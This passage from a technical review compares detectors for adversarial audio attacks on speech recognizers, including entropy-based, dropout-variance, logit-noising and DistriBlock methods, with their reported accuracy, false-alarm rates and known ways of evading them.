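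Taking the maximum entropy over time steps could make a long benign recording look more suspicious than a short one, because a recording with more time steps is more likely to have one with high entropy. This matters less for strings of a few digits than for dictation or phone calls.

### Results on spoken digits

The speech came from TIDIGITS, a collection in which 326 men, women and children each read about 77 strings of one to seven digits. Däubener and colleagues trained the recognizers on about 8,000 of these recordings and measured their accuracy, defined as one minus the word error rate, on 1,000 others.

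| Network | Accuracy on benign recordings |
|---|---|
| Ordinary feed-forward network | 99.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 99.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.3% |
| Bayesian network | 98.1% |

The attack was white-box and targeted, and its targets were random strings of one to five digits. The researchers tested each detector on 1,000 benign recordings and 1,000 adversarial examples. These are the AUROC scores:

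| Network | Variance | aKLD | Mutual information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed-forward network | – | – | – | 0.989 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.455 | 0.892 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.637 | 0.443 | 0.498 | 0.978 |
| Bayesian network | 0.667 | 0.777 | 0.794 | 0.988 |

They suspected that quieter perturbations would be harder to detect, so they repeated the test with the limit on the perturbation's amplitude cut by 60%:

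| Network | Variance | aKLD | Mutual information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed-forward network | – | – | – | 0.997 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.461 | 0.624 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.937 | 0.578 | 0.411 | 0.991 |
| Bayesian network | 0.489 | 0.448 | 0.462 | 0.998 |

Entropy scored at least 0.978 on every network in both tests. It did about as well on the ordinary network as on the others, so a developer who only wants to detect attacks has no reason to use a Bayesian network or run a network 100 times with dropout.

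Many of the measures that need several predictions scored no better than guessing, and the same measure could do well in one test and badly in the other. The variance and mutual information should be similar, but on quieter attacks against the dropout network one scored 0.937 and the other 0.411. The Gaussian may be part of the problem. If a few benign recordings have very high values, they pull its mean upward, and adversarial examples with moderately high values can then be closer to the mean than most benign recordings are. This would explain how a measure can score below 0.5.

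The exception is mutual information on the deep ensemble, which scored 0.993 and 0.964. The first figure is slightly higher than entropy's, but with 1,000 recordings of each kind the difference could easily be chance. An ensemble may suit this measure because its members are trained separately, so they differ more than random parts of a single network do. Smith and Gal found that a single dropout network could be very confident about meaningless images, and that combining several reduced the problem. An ensemble also resembles a set of auxiliary recognizers, since an attack that works better on some members than on others makes them disagree.

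Quieter attacks were easier to detect with entropy on all four networks, contrary to what the researchers had suspected. This is likely because a louder perturbation lets the attacker raise the probability of the target further, which makes the output less uncertain. The quieter attack also produced less of the target text. The AUROC scores count every adversarial example, including those that failed to produce their target, and Däubener and colleagues don't give separate scores for the successful ones. If failed attacks leave the network with similar probabilities for two digits, they are probably easier to detect than successful attacks.

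The paper plots detection rates against false positive rates for the Bayesian network, but it doesn't give the false positive rate at any particular threshold, and the AUROC can't substitute for that rate.

### Why the attack often missed its target

Däubener and colleagues also found that the Bayesian, dropout and ensemble networks were harder to attack than the ordinary network, independently of the detector. For each network and perturbation limit, they compared the transcripts of 100 adversarial examples with the target. The transcripts' accuracy in matching the target rose as the limit increased and then leveled off. It reached only 40% to 70% on those three networks and was almost 50% higher on the ordinary one.

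The researchers call this a tremendous increase in robustness, which seems too strong when the attacker still gets about half of the digits right. The original words were equally hard to recover on all four networks, so an attacker who only wants to spoil the transcript would do as well against a Bayesian network as against an ordinary one.

Randomness explains part of the effect. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker computes the perturbation on one random draw of the network, while the defender runs the result on another. For a classifier with straight decision boundaries, they prove that the attack fails exactly when the following holds for every wrong class *c*:

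( *f*_y − *f*_c ) / ( ‖∇(*f*_y − *f*_c)‖ · cos α ) > ‖δ‖

The numerator is the lead of the correct class *y* over class *c*, and the gradient ∇ measures how fast this lead can change as the input changes. α is the angle between the attacker's perturbation δ and the direction that would work best on the defender's draw. If the two directions match, cos α is 1 and the attacker needs the smallest perturbation. At 60 degrees, cos α is 0.5 and the perturbation must be twice as large. At 90 degrees or more, no perturbation in that direction will produce class *c*.

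An attacker can reduce the angle by averaging over more draws, and in Däubener and Fischer's experiments on images this made attacks stronger. Averaging can't remove the angle entirely, because the defender's draw is still random. The number of draws the defender uses makes almost no difference. On CIFAR10, one dropout network classified 42.6% of attacked images correctly with a single draw and 42.8% with 100.

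In the speech experiments, however, averaging made the attack weaker. Adversarial examples computed on several draws were more likely to be recognized as the original digits than those computed on one, so the researchers used a single draw to give the attacker the advantage. They suggest that the Viterbi decoder, which image classifiers lack, is responsible because it favors outputs that are consistent over time.

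This account doesn't apply to the deep ensemble, because the attacker and the defender use the same five networks. Fooling all five together may be harder than fooling one, but an attacker with white-box access can see every network in full. A stronger attack on the whole ensemble might therefore remove much of its advantage.

### Conflicting evidence from images

Similar methods have done much worse on images. Smith and Gal trained a dropout network to tell cats from dogs and tested it against several standard attacks. Against one of them, entropy had an AUROC of 0.07 and mutual information had an AUROC of 0.73. A score of 0.07 means the network was nearly always more certain about attacked images than about ordinary ones. Smith and Gal explain that an attack raises the probability of a wrong class, which tends to lower the entropy because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Mutual information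 can't exceed the entropy, so a sufficiently confident wrong answer lowers both.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, later found several errors in Smith and Gal's code, one of which made the network reject clean images along with attacked ones. After they fixed these errors, neither entropy nor mutual information detected attacks better than guessing. In the speech study, too, measures of epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over plain entropy, but there entropy did detect attacks.

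Feng and colleagues' own experiments suggest that detection depends on the strength of the attack. They tested dropout and three kinds of Bayesian network on images, using a score where anything below 50 is worse than guessing. For a dropout network that classifies handwritten digits, the score was 83 under a simple single-step attack. It fell to 25 under an attack that improves the perturbation repeatedly, even though this attack was not designed to reduce the uncertainty. At that score, the detector was rejecting clean images before attacked ones.

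The attack on the spoken digits also improved its perturbations repeatedly, so this can't be the whole explanation. Speech may be harder to attack without leaving traces because the attacker has to control a long series of output distributions, while an image attack needs only one confident wrong answer. A few time steps where the original digit and the target remain about equally likely may not keep the attacker from getting the intended transcript, but they raise the maximum entropy. If so, the detector's success depends on attackers stopping before they have fixed them.

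Feng and colleagues also found that Bayesian methods gave no real protection against attacks. Under the repeated attack, the dropout network classified 0.5% of the handwritten digits correctly and an ordinary network 1.1%. The conflict with the speech results is less direct than it seems, because Feng and colleagues measured how often the networks still gave the correct answer. On speech, too, the special networks were no better at preserving the original words. Däubener and colleagues found an advantage only in resisting a chosen target.

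### Clean digits and an attacker who ignores entropy

The recognizer only had to distinguish ten digits. NIST's *Studio Quality Speaker-Independent Connected-Digit Corpus (TIDIGITS) CD-ROM Set* (1991) lists eleven words, because speakers say both "zero" and "oh". With so few words, all recorded in a studio, a good recognizer is rarely unsure about benign speech, so an attack stands out. Everyday speech contains names, homophones and background noise, which can flatten the output distribution without any attack. Däubener and colleagues did not test the detector on noisy benign recordings, so their results don't show whether it would mistake them for attacks.

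They called for a test on a recognizer with a large vocabulary, where they expected differences between the four networks to appear. Yang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Closed-model Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Modeling*, added a Bayesian layer to three such recognizers and measured how far the layer's output distributions shifted. On LibriSpeech recordings with untargeted black-box attacks, the AUROC was 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.80 to 0.83 for a detector that compares partial and full transcripts. The false positive rate was high, at 5% to 6%. The experiment didn't include a detector based on the entropy of an ordinary network, so it doesn't show whether the Bayesian layer improves on one.

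Later detectors reused different parts of the digit study. Some apply dropout to a full-sized recognizer and compare whole transcripts. DistriBlock, by Pizarro and colleagues, uses entropy and a Gaussian fitted to benign recordings, and it works on large-vocabulary recognizers without any special network.

The attacker in the digit study knew every parameter of the recognizer but optimized only for the target transcript and did not try to keep the entropy normal. The AUROC scores therefore don't cover attacks that optimize for both, even though a white-box attacker can compute gradients for the entropy as easily as for the transcript.

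## Repeated transcription with dropout in DeepSpeech

*Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin, 2020) uses dropout to get several transcripts of one recording, whereas the digit study used it to get several sets of probabilities. The detector runs DeepSpeech 50 times on the same audio, randomly switching off different units each time, and measures how much the transcripts vary. Like MVP-EARS, it compares transcripts, but it needs only the protected recognizer.

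The method relies on dropout changing the transcripts of adversarial audio more often than those of ordinary speech. Many attacks make each target character score only slightly higher than the alternatives when all of the network's units are active. When some units are dropped, an alternative may score higher and change the transcript. Transcripts of ordinary speech should be more stable because DeepSpeech was trained with dropout, with 5% of the units in most layers off at any time, and so learned to transcribe speech with units missing.

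### Variance in an image detector

The idea comes from Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, who built a detector for image classifiers. They run the classifier *T* = 50 times with dropout on. Each run *t* gives a list of class probabilities *y*ₜ, and ȳ is the average of these lists. The uncertainty of the image is

*U* = (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*y*ₜ‖² − ‖ȳ‖²

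where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This is the variance measure from the digit study, added up over the classes. If two runs both give (0.9, 0.1), *U* is 0. If one gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), *U* is 0.32.

Feinman and colleagues compared each attacked image with its original. The table shows how often the attack raised the variance for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small color pictures (CIFAR10).

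| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Repeated steps, stopping once the classifier is fooled | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Repeated steps, continuing well past that point | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's image attack | 98.5% | 92.9% |

Variance is a less reliable sign of attacks that push the image far into the wrong class, as the third row shows. On CIFAR10, these attacks hardly ever raised the variance above that of the original image. On MNIST, they raised it in most cases, but less often than the other attacks did. Feinman and colleagues handled such cases with another measure, which estimates how close the network's internal features are to those of training images of the predicted class. Their AUROC scores of 0.86 to 0.93 on three image collections are for the two measures combined, so they don't show how well dropout works alone.

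This variance can't be computed for transcripts, because texts have no average. For example, "open door" and "over dog" differ in length, and no string is halfway between them. Comparing characters position by position doesn't help, since one missing letter shifts all the letters after it. "Open door" and "pen door" differ by one letter but match at only one position.

One solution is to use the probabilities instead of the text. Every run of DeepSpeech on the same recording produces a table of the same size, with a row for each time step and a column for each token, so a detector can average the 50 tables and measure how far each one is from the average. Jayashankar and colleagues tried this, but comparing transcripts worked better, possibly because CTC gives the same text for many different alignments. If dropout moves a letter to a neighboring time step, the table changes a lot but the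 transcript stays the same. Benign recordings may therefore look unstable in the tables even when the text never changes.

### Edit distances and the medoid

The transcript detector replaces subtraction with edit distance and the average with a medoid, the member of a set that is closest to all the others. It works in six steps:

1. DeepSpeech transcribes the recording 50 times with dropout on.
2. The detector computes the distance *d* between every two of these transcripts, 1,225 pairs in all. It uses the Damerau-Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighboring characters that turns one text into the other.
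3. It selects the medoid *m*, the transcript with the smallest total distance to the other 49.
4. It makes a histogram of the distances from the medoid, which shows how many transcripts are identical to it, how many are one edit away, and so on.
5. It reduces the histogram to its first four moments.
6. A linear support vector machine, trained on benign and adversarial recordings, classifies the recording from these four numbers.

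In its simplest form, the *k*th moment is the average of the distances raised to the power *k*:

*M*ₖ = (1/50) Σᵢ *d*(*s*ᵢ, *m*)ᵏ

where *s*ᵢ is the *i*th transcript. The first moment is the mean distance. Higher moments give more weight to transcripts far from the medoid. (Statisticians often subtract the mean before computing the second and later moments, which changes the values but describes the same histogram.)

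Here is an invented example with five runs instead of 50. Suppose an attacker has hidden the command "open door" in a recording, and DeepSpeech with dropout outputs the transcripts below. The numbers are the edit distances between the transcripts.

| Transcript | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: open door | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Run 2: open door | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
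| Run 3: open dor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Run 4: oven door | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Run 5: over dog | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 14 |

The medoid is "open door", which has the lowest total distance to the other transcripts. The distances from it are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the histogram has two transcripts at 0, two at 1 and one at 4. The four moments are 1.2, 3.6, 13.2 and 51.6. Suppose an ordinary recording of "good night" produces that text four times and "good nigh" once. The distances are then 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and all four moments are 0.2.

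The higher moments help when the mean doesn't separate two recordings. Distances of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2 also have a mean of 1.2, but their fourth moment is only 6.8. A recording with many small variations, such as a name that could be spelled in several ways, might produce distances like these, while an attack that occasionally collapses would produce a few very distant transcripts.

In this example, the medoid is the attacker's sentence, but the detector would work just as well if the medoid were nonsense. The detector is not meant to recover what the speaker said.

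### Accuracy on five attacks

For most of their experiments, Jayashankar and colleagues used 500 randomly chosen clips from Common Voice, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. The target transcript was always "okay google unlock phone and delete files". They tested the detector on five kinds of attack:

| Attack | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech | 96.5% |
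| The same attack, made robust to dropout | 88.5% |
| The same attack, made robust to noise reduction | 88.5% |
| Qin and colleagues' psychoacoustic attack, adapted to DeepSpeech | 92.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack on urban sounds | 93.9% |

A simpler defense is to run standard noise-reduction software on the audio, which can remove some or all of a Carlini and Wagner perturbation, so that DeepSpeech no longer outputs the target. For the attack in the third row, Jayashankar and colleagues therefore included noise reduction in the optimization, so that DeepSpeech still output the target after noise reduction. The urban sounds in the last row are recordings of streets, construction sites and cars. They test whether the detector also works when the host audio isn't speech.

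These figures come from the four-moment classifier, which was the most accurate on every attack. The alternatives included a threshold on the mean distance alone and a support vector machine that received the whole histogram. The histogram contains more information than four moments, but a classifier trained on a few hundred clips may have trouble learning which parts matter.

The test set was small, at 30% of 500 clips, or 150. Even if each clip appeared both clean and attacked, a result of 92.0% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. The detector clearly did worse on the two robust attacks than on the plain one, but which of the psychoacoustic attack and the urban sounds ranked higher could be chance.

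Accuracy also combines missed attacks with false alarms. If the errors on the plain attack were split evenly between the two, the false positive rate would be 3.5%. At that rate, with one attack per 10,000 recordings, only about one alarm in 360 would be real. MVP-EARS had a much lower false positive rate, but it was tested on cleaner recordings than these volunteers' clips.

The only target sentence has 41 characters, and dropout can cause errors in more places in a long text. Unless a detector divides the distances by the length of the text, it may learn to flag long, unstable transcripts and miss an unstable "open door". Two-word commands would be a harder test for this reason, and also because they are easier to make stable.

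Jayashankar and colleagues also compared their detector with an entropy-based one modeled on the digit study, which Däubener and colleagues had published shortly before. The four-moment classifier was more accurate on every attack. This is some evidence that comparing transcripts works better on DeepSpeech, but the comparison was uneven. The entropy detector applied a threshold to one number, while the support vector machine combined four. Jayashankar and colleagues describe the entropy detector's number as the entropy of the uncertainty distributions from the dropout runs, whereas the digit study took the highest entropy at any time step and fitted a Gaussian to benign recordings. The result may therefore be little evidence of how well the original entropy detector works.

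Using entropy also takes far less computation, because it needs only one run of an ordinary network, while this detector needs 50 runs. At the speed of DeepSpeech 0.1.0 in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, 50 runs one after another would take more than seven minutes. A graphics processor can do many runs at once, which reduces the delay but not the amount of computation. A voice assistant that has to answer within a second or so could hardly use this detector, though a company checking stored recordings might.

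### Attacking through the dropout

An attacker who knows about the detector can keep dropout on while computing the perturbation, so that DeepSpeech still outputs the target transcript whichever units are dropped. If all 50 transcripts are the same, every distance is 0 and the recording looks more stable than most real speech. The dropout-robust attack in the table keeps dropout on at a rate of 0.05, the rate DeepSpeech was trained with.

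This attack defeats a detector that also uses a dropout rate of 0.05. Jayashankar and colleagues raised the detector's rate to 0.1 in response, and the 88.5% accuracy depends on that change. The attacker therefore prepared for half as much dropout as the detector applied. Even so, the detector's error rate rose from 3.5% on the plain attack to 11.5% on this one.

Jayashankar and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to attack through dropout at a rate of 0.1. In their experiments, no attack computed with a dropout rate above 0.05 succeeded. They also tried to make an attack that would survive both noise reduction and dropout, but abandoned it because it did not converge in a reasonable time.

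These failures show that the attack is difficult with their method, recognizer and 41-character target. They are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do, because an optimization that has not converged may need more computing time, a louder perturbation or a better starting point. Zeng and colleagues had similarly failed to fool two recognizers at once, but others later succeeded with different methods.

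Jayashankar and colleagues suggest that attacks fail at dropout rates above 0.05 because DeepSpeech was trained at 0.05. This explanation also counts against generalizing the limit to other recognizers. If it is right, the obstacle is a mismatch between the dropout rates in training and in use, and a rate of 0.1 should be no special barrier in a recognizer trained at 0.1. Olivier and colleagues later computed attacks with dropout on, typically at 0.1, in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT recognizers trained that way, and these recognizers output 87% to 88% of the target words.

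That result shows that attackers can compute effective targeted attacks through dropout at 0.1, but not that the study's examples would pass this detector. The study didn't transcribe them 50 times with dropout and measure the variation, and even an error in one word out of eight could produce large edit distances if the error changed from run to run.

A defender could stay ahead of attackers by always using more dropout than the recognizer had in training. But the recognizer wasn't trained to handle that much dropout on ordinary speech either, so benign transcripts will vary more as the rate rises, and at some point they will vary as much as the adversarial ones. The detector works only at dropout rates that disturb attacks noticeably more than ordinary speech, and a better attack narrows that range.

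Evidence from images suggests that a better attack is possible. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector with 98% success, although they needed larger perturbations. Larger perturbations could be more of a problem in speech, where the attacker has to control a whole sentence rather than one label. But the experiment with a dropout rate of 0.05 shows that the same approach works on DeepSpeech when the attacker and the detector use the same rate.

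### Adding noise to the logits

A detector can also test how stable a transcript is without rerunning the network. In *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising*, Park, Ji and Kim (2021) add random noise to DeepSpeech's logits, the scores the network gives each character before converting them into probabilities. They then decode the noisy scores and compare the result with the original transcript.

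The method uses the gap between the highest logit at a time step and the next ones. Park and colleagues measured this gap in 50 benign recordings and 50 adversarial examples. Most gaps in the adversarial examples were around 4 to 6, while gaps in benign speech varied more and were often larger, up to about 10. They suspect that the highest logit in an adversarial example belongs to the target and the ones just below it to the words people hear, which the audio still has to contain.

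The noise is Gaussian with a mean of zero. If one character leads another by a gap *g*, and the noise on each has standard deviation σ, the chance that they change places is

P(swap) = Φ( −*g* / (σ√2) )

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With σ = 3, the level that Park and colleagues chose, a lead of 5 disappears about 12% of the time and a lead of 10 about 1% of the time. A character has many rivals, so the chance that at least one of them overtakes it is higher. By Park and colleagues' estimate, it was 40% to 45% for adversarial examples. For benign recordings it was 2% or 24%, depending on whether the audio went straight into the recognizer or through a loudspeaker and microphone first.

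In one of their examples, noise changes a benign transcript from "fresh nell" to "fresh gnell". The same level of noise turns part of an adversarial transcript, "is advers", into "iesi hiayof vverse".

Park and colleagues measure how much the noise changes the transcript using the character error rate, which is the word error rate computed on letters. The detector decodes four noisy versions, averages their error rates against the original transcript and flags the recording if the average is above 60%. (One sentence in the paper reverses this rule.) Choosing the noise level involves a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. In a trial on 200 recordings, half of them attacks, each noise level was paired with a suitable error threshold. The detector missed 21% of the attacks at a standard deviation of 2 and falsely flagged 16% of the benign recordings at 4. At 3, it missed 1% and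 falsely flagged 3%.

The main test used DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and LibriSpeech recordings, along with a few published examples of two further attacks:

| Attack | Route | Benign recordings flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | File | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Genetic search with gradient estimation | File | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Weighted sampling | File | 0 of 6 | 0 of 11 |
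| Attack optimized for simulated rooms | Loudspeaker | 3 of 500 | 7 of 500 |
| Metamorph | Loudspeaker | 0 of 4 | 1 of 16 |

The loudspeaker results are the most informative, because attacks that survive echo and background noise usually survive other disturbances too. Yang and colleagues' comparison of partial and full transcripts missed 59% to 61% of the attacks in the fourth row. A detector that filters the audio and transcribes it again missed nearly all of them, and one that adds artificial echo missed 10.6%. Averaging eight noisy versions instead of four helped logit noising a little, reducing the number of missed attacks from seven to two.

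Zero false alarms in 500 recordings is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, if one recording in 10,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 60 would be real. The benign speech was again clean audiobook reading. Playing it through the loudspeaker was enough to raise the estimated chance of a swap from 2% to 24%, so street noise or a poor phone line could bring benign gaps still closer to those of an attack.

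Park and colleagues also tried attacks hidden in songs and report a false negative rate of 98.11%. This is presumably the detection rate, since they call the result good and a false negative rate that high would mean the detector missed almost all the attacks. They expect the method to work on Kaldi and Lingvo too, but tested it only on DeepSpeech.

They did not try an adaptive attack, but they predict that one would be difficult because the attacker would have to produce the target and also widen the gaps at every time step, which would take a lot of computation. Abdullah and colleagues had already made high-confidence examples for DeepSpeech, which gives reason to doubt this prediction. Transcripts that confident should usually have wide gaps, and producing them required a louder perturbation but not a prohibitive amount of computation.

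Logit noising is easier to attack than dropout in one respect. Dropout changes the network at random, so an attacker has to find a perturbation that works on many versions of it. Logit noising leaves the network unchanged and adds noise only to its scores, so an attacker with white-box access can calculate the exact gaps between the scores before the noise is added. In 2022, Han, Xu and colleagues presented an attack against such detectors in *Evading Logits-Based Detections to Audio Adversarial Examples by Logits-Traction Attack*.

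## Statistics of the recognizer's output probabilities: DistriBlock

DistriBlock takes the output distributions from one ordinary run of the recognizer, reduces them to a few numbers and checks whether those numbers are normal for real speech. Unlike repeated dropout and logit noising, it does not disturb the recognizer and look for changes in the transcript. Pizarro and colleagues designed it for any recognizer that assigns probabilities to tokens at each time step, as most modern ones do. Like the entropy detector in the digit study, it relies on the assumption that an attack makes the recognizer less certain, but the recognizers here have large vocabularies and cover four languages.

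### Six characteristics and 24 scores

At each time step, DistriBlock computes six characteristics. Four describe the output distribution itself: the median, minimum and maximum of the token probabilities, and the entropy. The other two measure how much the distribution changes before the next step. One is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KLD), which the digit study used to compare several predictions for the same time step. Here it compares *p*ₜ and *p*ₜ₊₁, the distributions at two successive steps. It is zero when they are identical and has no upper limit. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average *m*, so the order no longer matters and the value cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69:

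JSD = ½ KLD(*p*ₜ ‖ *m*) + ½ KLD(*p*ₜ₊₁ ‖ *m*)

Neighboring slices of audio overlap, so a recognizer often predicts the same token several times in a row. Pizarro and colleagues included the divergences because they expected the perturbation to break up these smooth sequences. This argument fits CTC recognizers better than encoder-decoder ones, whose successive distributions correspond to different tokens and should differ even for clean speech.

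Here is an invented example with five tokens and three time steps. The recognizer gives the same token a high probability at steps 1 and 2, then spreads the probability over several tokens at step 3.

| Step | Probabilities | Median | Minimum | Maximum | Entropy | KLD to next step | JSD to next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
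| 2 | 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.00 | – | – |

DistriBlock then pools each column into one number for the whole recording by taking its mean, median, minimum or maximum. In the example, the mean entropy is 0.48, the median 0.22 and the maximum 1.00. The one uncertain step determines the maximum but has little effect on the median. Six characteristics and four ways of pooling give 24 scores.

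Pizarro and colleagues ranked the scores by how well each one separated benign recordings from Carlini and Wagner examples. These are the AUROC scores, averaged over seven recognizers:

| Characteristic | Mean over steps | Median over steps | Maximum over steps | Minimum over steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 0.987 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.824 |
| Entropy | 0.987 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.770 |
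| Maximum probability | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.776 | 0.952 |
| Minimum probability | 0.954 | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.775 |
| KLD | 0.916 | 0.671 | 0.832 | 0.707 |
| JSD | 0.672 | 0.637 | 0.848 | 0.667 |

Scores that depend on the recognizer's most confident step, such as the minimum entropy, do poorly because even an attacked recording usually has one step where the output is clear. The maximum entropy, which the digit study used, ranks third. The divergences are weaker overall. The mean KLD scored 0.95 and 0.98 on the two CTC recognizers but ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 on the encoder-decoder ones, roughly as expected from the objection above. The JSD doesn't follow this pattern.

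Pizarro and colleagues were surprised by the median's success and do not explain it. The median may reflect how little probability the recognizer gives to irrelevant tokens. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, the one in the middle of the ranking is almost never a plausible candidate, so its probability should be close to zero. If the attack makes the whole distribution slightly flatter, this probability rises even when the target token remains far more probable than any other.

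### A Gaussian, a vote and a small network

The first type of detector fits a Gaussian to one score of benign recordings, as in the digit study. Its main version uses the mean of the medians as the score. The second type takes a majority vote among the three, five, seven or nine best Gaussian detectors. The third is a neural network with three layers of 72 units, trained on all the characteristics of 80 benign recordings and 80 Carlini and Wagner adversarial examples.

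Fitting the Gaussian requires no adversarial examples, but choosing the best of 24 scores did. This choice probably inflates the results only slightly, since the mean entropy, which was an obvious candidate beforehand, did equally well. Tuning the score to a single recognizer is riskier. For an English recognizer with a language model, the best score was the highest probability at any time step, with an AUROC of 0.995. On a Mandarin recognizer, the same score had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

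All three types need little computation. The neural network added about 0.02 seconds per recording, or 5% of the transcription time, whereas the dropout detector needs 50 runs of the recognizer.

### Targeted attacks in four languages

The experiments covered three recognizer designs: an encoder-decoder with a recurrent long short-term memory (LSTM) decoder, a CTC recognizer built on wav2vec 2.0, and a Transformer encoder-decoder. Their vocabularies ranged from 32 characters to 21,128 tokens. For each recognizer, the researchers used 100 test recordings of up to five seconds and attacked each one with a different target sentence that had as many tokens as the original. Nearly every attack produced its target exactly.

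They also mixed room echo and background noise into the benign recordings to check whether the detector mistakes difficult speech for an attack. The table shows the Gaussian detector's results on the Carlini and Wagner attack.

| Recognizer | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, noisy | AUROC, clean | AUROC, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 15.7% | 31.7% | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| LSTM, English | 5.4% | 8.5% | 0.999 | 0.997 |
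| LSTM, English, with language model | 4.2% | 5.7% | 0.951 | 0.945 |
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 4.4% | 8.5% | 0.990 | 0.957 |
| wav2vec 2.0, German | 8.7% | 16.1% | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 4.8% | 7.4% | 0.989 | 0.957 |
| Transformer, English | 3.1% | 11.9% | 1.000 | 0.977 |
| Average | | | 0.989 | 0.970 |

The noise test matters because the digit study used only studio recordings. Noise doubled the Italian recognizer's error rate but lowered the AUROC by only 0.03. The recognizer's predictions were evidently still less uncertain for noisy speech than for attacked speech, even when it got many words wrong.

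The Gaussian detector did just as well on psychoacoustic attacks, averaging 0.990. The neural network averaged 0.988 on them, although it was trained only on Carlini and Wagner examples. Yang and colleagues' comparison of partial and full transcripts averaged 0.953 on Carlini and Wagner examples with clean benign speech. Noise flooding, which measures how much random noise it takes to change the transcript, averaged 0.896.

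Short sentences were no harder for the detector. The AUROC was above 0.98 for almost every sentence length from two words upward, though each figure is based on few recordings because the 100 attacks were spread over nine lengths. The dropout detector was tested with only one target, 41 characters long, which left the effect of length unknown.

None of the attacks transferred. Examples made for one recognizer had a word error rate of 99% to 106% against the attacker's target text when tested on another recognizer in the same language. An auxiliary recognizer would therefore have exposed these attacks too, but it would have required a second transcription.

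### False alarms at the chosen thresholds

Pizarro and colleagues also set a threshold for each detector, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 1% and a detection rate of at least 50%. Averaged over both attacks and over clean and noisy speech, accuracy was 91.6% for the Gaussian classifier, 90.0% to 91.5% for the voting classifiers and 92.6% for the neural network. They report an average false positive rate of 1% for all of them.

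The detailed results suggest a different reading, at least for the Gaussian and the votes. They make sense only if "positive" means benign, so that the reported false positive rate is the share of attacks the detector missed. On the Italian recognizer, the Gaussian detector has 96 "true positives" out of 100 against each of the Carlini and Wagner, psychoacoustic, genetic and Kenansville attacks, and 77 when noisy benign recordings replace the clean ones. It has 0, 1, 84 and 40 "false positives" for the same four attacks. These can't be benign clips flagged as attacks, because at a fixed threshold that number doesn't depend on the attack.

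On this reading, the Gaussian detector flagged 83 of the 700 clean benign recordings, or 12%. The number flagged per 100 ranged from zero on two of the English recognizers to 25 on the Mandarin Transformer and 33 on the English recognizer with a language model. Including noisy speech raises the average to about 16%. If one recording in 10,000 is an attack, a 12% false positive rate means only about one alarm in 1,200 is real.

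The AUROC scores are unaffected, because they don't depend on which class counts as positive. A developer could choose a threshold that gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. But the study doesn't report the detection rate when 1% of benign clips are wrongly flagged, and 100 benign clips per recognizer are too few to measure false positive rates much lower than that.

The older detectors raised more false alarms than DistriBlock on some recognizers. Noise flooding flagged 33 of 100 clean clips on the Italian recognizer, and the comparison of partial and full transcripts flagged 36, with thresholds chosen in the same way. On both Mandarin recognizers, however, one of the two older detectors was more accurate than any version of DistriBlock.

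### Untargeted attacks

DistriBlock is much less reliable against untargeted attacks, in which the attacker only wants to spoil the transcript. The researchers tested the same detectors on three such attacks, without retraining the neural network. Word error rates in this table are relative to the recognizer's own transcripts of the clean recordings.

| Attack | Word error rate it caused | AUROC, Gaussian | AUROC, neural network |
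|---|---|---|---|
| Kenansville | 41–74% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PGD | 90–126% | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Genetic | 18–44% | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Pizarro and colleagues say the genetic attack was poorly detected because it left most words intact. This can't explain the result for PGD, which ruined nearly every transcript. On the English Transformer, the Gaussian's AUROC was 1.00 for targeted attacks and 0.75 for PGD. An untargeted attack doesn't have to force a particular sentence, so it can push the recognizer toward whichever wrong output is easiest to produce. The recognizer may then be fairly certain of a wrong output.

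At the thresholds described above, the Gaussian classifier missed 49% of the untargeted attacks on average (Pizarro and colleagues again call this the false positive rate). On the English Transformer, it missed all 100 PGD examples and all 100 genetic ones. The best vote, which used five scores, missed 42%.

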